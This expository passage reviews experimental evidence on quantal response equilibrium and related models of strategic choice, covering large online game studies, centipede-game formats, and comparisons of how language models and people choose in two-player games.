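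In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 17 times as many games. They generated 1,208 games with two actions for each player and counted each role as a separate game, which gives 2,416. About 4,700 people recruited online made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 different games, each once and against a new opponent, and learned no results until the end.

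The study also trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, without any theory of how people play. It scored the other models by completeness, a scale on which coin tossing gets 0% and the network gets 100%. All scores refer to games that a model had not seen during fitting:

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Logit QRE | 76.5% |
| Level-1 quantal response | 77.5% |
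| Logit QRE with risk aversion | 78% |
| Level-1 quantal response with risk aversion | 82% |
| Logit QRE with risk aversion and misjudged noise | 86% |
| Level-2 quantal response with risk aversion and misjudged noise | 86% |
| Neural network | 100% |

Even 24% overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts, because it reflects only how well the predictions correlate with the choices. By squared error, Nash equilibrium does worse than random guessing.

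"Misjudged noise" means that people can believe their opponents are more or less precise than themselves. In the simpler versions, one step of reasoning does slightly better than equilibrium, but this advantage disappears once people can misjudge others' noise. When Zhu and colleagues tested the fitted models on 500 new games and 1,008 new people, the equilibrium, two-step and three-step versions were again almost equal, with mean squared errors between 0.016 and 0.017. The equilibrium version is no longer strictly a QRE, though, because its players hold wrong beliefs about one another. The results therefore support noisy choices much more clearly than any particular number of reasoning steps, and they count against the assumption that players' beliefs are correct.

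The results from Zhu and colleagues provide little evidence about matching pennies, because the study left out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium. In many of the games it included, a player has one action that is better whatever the opponent does. That player does not need to predict the opponent, so all these theories favour the same action.

### Noise that depends on the game

The network predicts choices better than the best of these models, which shows that choices follow patterns the models don't capture. The network probably captures most of what can be predicted. About 39 people played each game in each role, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 0.004 from chance alone. The network's error is 0.007, and logit QRE's is 0.027.

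To find out what the behavioural models were missing, Zhu and colleagues put small neural networks inside them. A network sets the precision for each game from its payoffs, and the logit formula uses that precision to calculate choice probabilities. This raised the equilibrium version from 86% to 94%. Letting beliefs about the opponent's noise also vary between games added only one more percentage point. The best model of this kind, which also lets the mix of reasoning levels vary, reached 97%. The networks had to learn a rule for setting these values from some games and apply it to others, whereas a precision can also be fitted separately to each game.

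Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of the games that go with noisier choices. The main ones were:

- a large gap between the most that each player could win
- the lack of an equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff
- larger and more variable payoffs
- more steps of reasoning needed to reach an equilibrium
- actions that are each better in different circumstances, so that people have to weigh gains against losses

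They combined these into an index of complexity. People took longer over games that scored high on the index, and in the second experiment they were less sure that they had chosen well in them. Both relationships are modest, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.24, and the index accounts for only a third of the variation in estimated precision.

The effect of payoff size poses a problem for logit QRE. The model predicts that choices become more accurate as payoffs grow, but lower precision in games with larger payoffs would offset at least part of that gain. Larger prizes also had only a weak effect in the Caltech games.

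### Games in which players take turns

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to take the larger share of a sum of money, which ends the game, or to pass. In most versions the sum grows each time someone passes. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies that the first player should take immediately, but people usually pass for a while.

In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people play six centipede games, each with six turns, in three formats. People either moved turn by turn, wrote a full plan for all of their turns, or wrote a short plan naming only the turn at which they would take. They took later when they wrote short plans, although standard theory predicts the same outcome in all three formats.

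QRE can explain why players take later when they plan ahead. A player who has reached the last turn loses a lot by passing. A player writing a plan loses almost nothing on average by including that pass, because the game will probably end sooner. A noisy planner therefore makes this mistake more often, which makes passing earlier more attractive to the other player. Cognitive hierarchy offers a different explanation. Only one of the four options in a short plan is to take at the first opportunity, so a level-0 player does this a quarter of the time instead of half the time. Higher levels expect this and wait longer.

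Hu and colleagues compared the log-likelihoods of both theories and a combination of the two:

| Model | Turn by turn | Full plan | Short plan | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy without noise | −1009 | −1939 | −1311 | −4270 |
| Logit QRE | −975 | −1789 | −1194 | −3986 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with logit noise | −920 | −1786 | −1166 | −3927 |

Adding noise to the cognitive hierarchy model improves the overall log-likelihood by 343. Replacing QRE's correct beliefs with the hierarchy improves it by only 59 and takes one more parameter. For full plans, the difference between the combined model and QRE isn't statistically significant. QRE outperforms the cognitive hierarchy model without noise in every format, even though Hu and colleagues had selected the games to bring out effects that cognitive hierarchy predicts.

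### Does QRE describe how language models play?

Zhao and colleagues also gave Selten and Chmura's twelve games to six OpenAI language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a "mini" version of each. The language models made 201,600 separate choices, each time seeing the payoffs but no earlier results. When they filled both roles, logit QRE had an average misfit of 0.243, about 26 times the figure for people. For choice frequencies near one half, a misfit of that size means the prediction is off by about 24 percentage points in each role. Correlated QRE had a slightly lower misfit, at 0.235.

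The gap doesn't show that language models are inherently harder to describe. The people had 200 rounds to learn, while the models had none. The human frequencies also average over many individuals, whose peculiarities partly cancel out, but each result for the language models describes one pairing. Zhao and colleagues also report figures for humans against AI, but no person played against a model. They calculated these figures by multiplying human frequencies by those of the language models, which makes the two players' choices independent by construction. Logit QRE, which assumes independence, fits these figures better than correlated QRE, with a misfit of 0.089 against 0.100.

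Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested four models that anyone can download. They used all 144 games that are possible when each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes without ties, with payoffs of 1 to 4 points. They measured sensitivity to payoffs with a logit response to an opponent who tosses a coin. This is level-1 quantal response and not an equilibrium, so the precisions below aren't estimates of QRE. For comparison, they used 64,944 human choices in the same games:

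| Player | Precision per point | Average level of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| People | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The levels come from a separate quantal level-k fit. GPT-OSS, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, has about the same precision as people, but for a different reason. It usually chose the action that game theory recommends, even when that action had no advantage against an opponent who chooses at random (82% of the time in those cases, according to the fitted curve). Because the measure assumes such an opponent, a player who thinks about what the opponent will really do can look insensitive to payoffs.

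Ferraz and colleagues also compared seven theories, including QRE, on games not used to fit them. Quantal level-k had the smallest prediction error for people and for three of the four language models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS, cognitive hierarchy had a slightly smaller error, but the difference was less than the uncertainty in the estimates.
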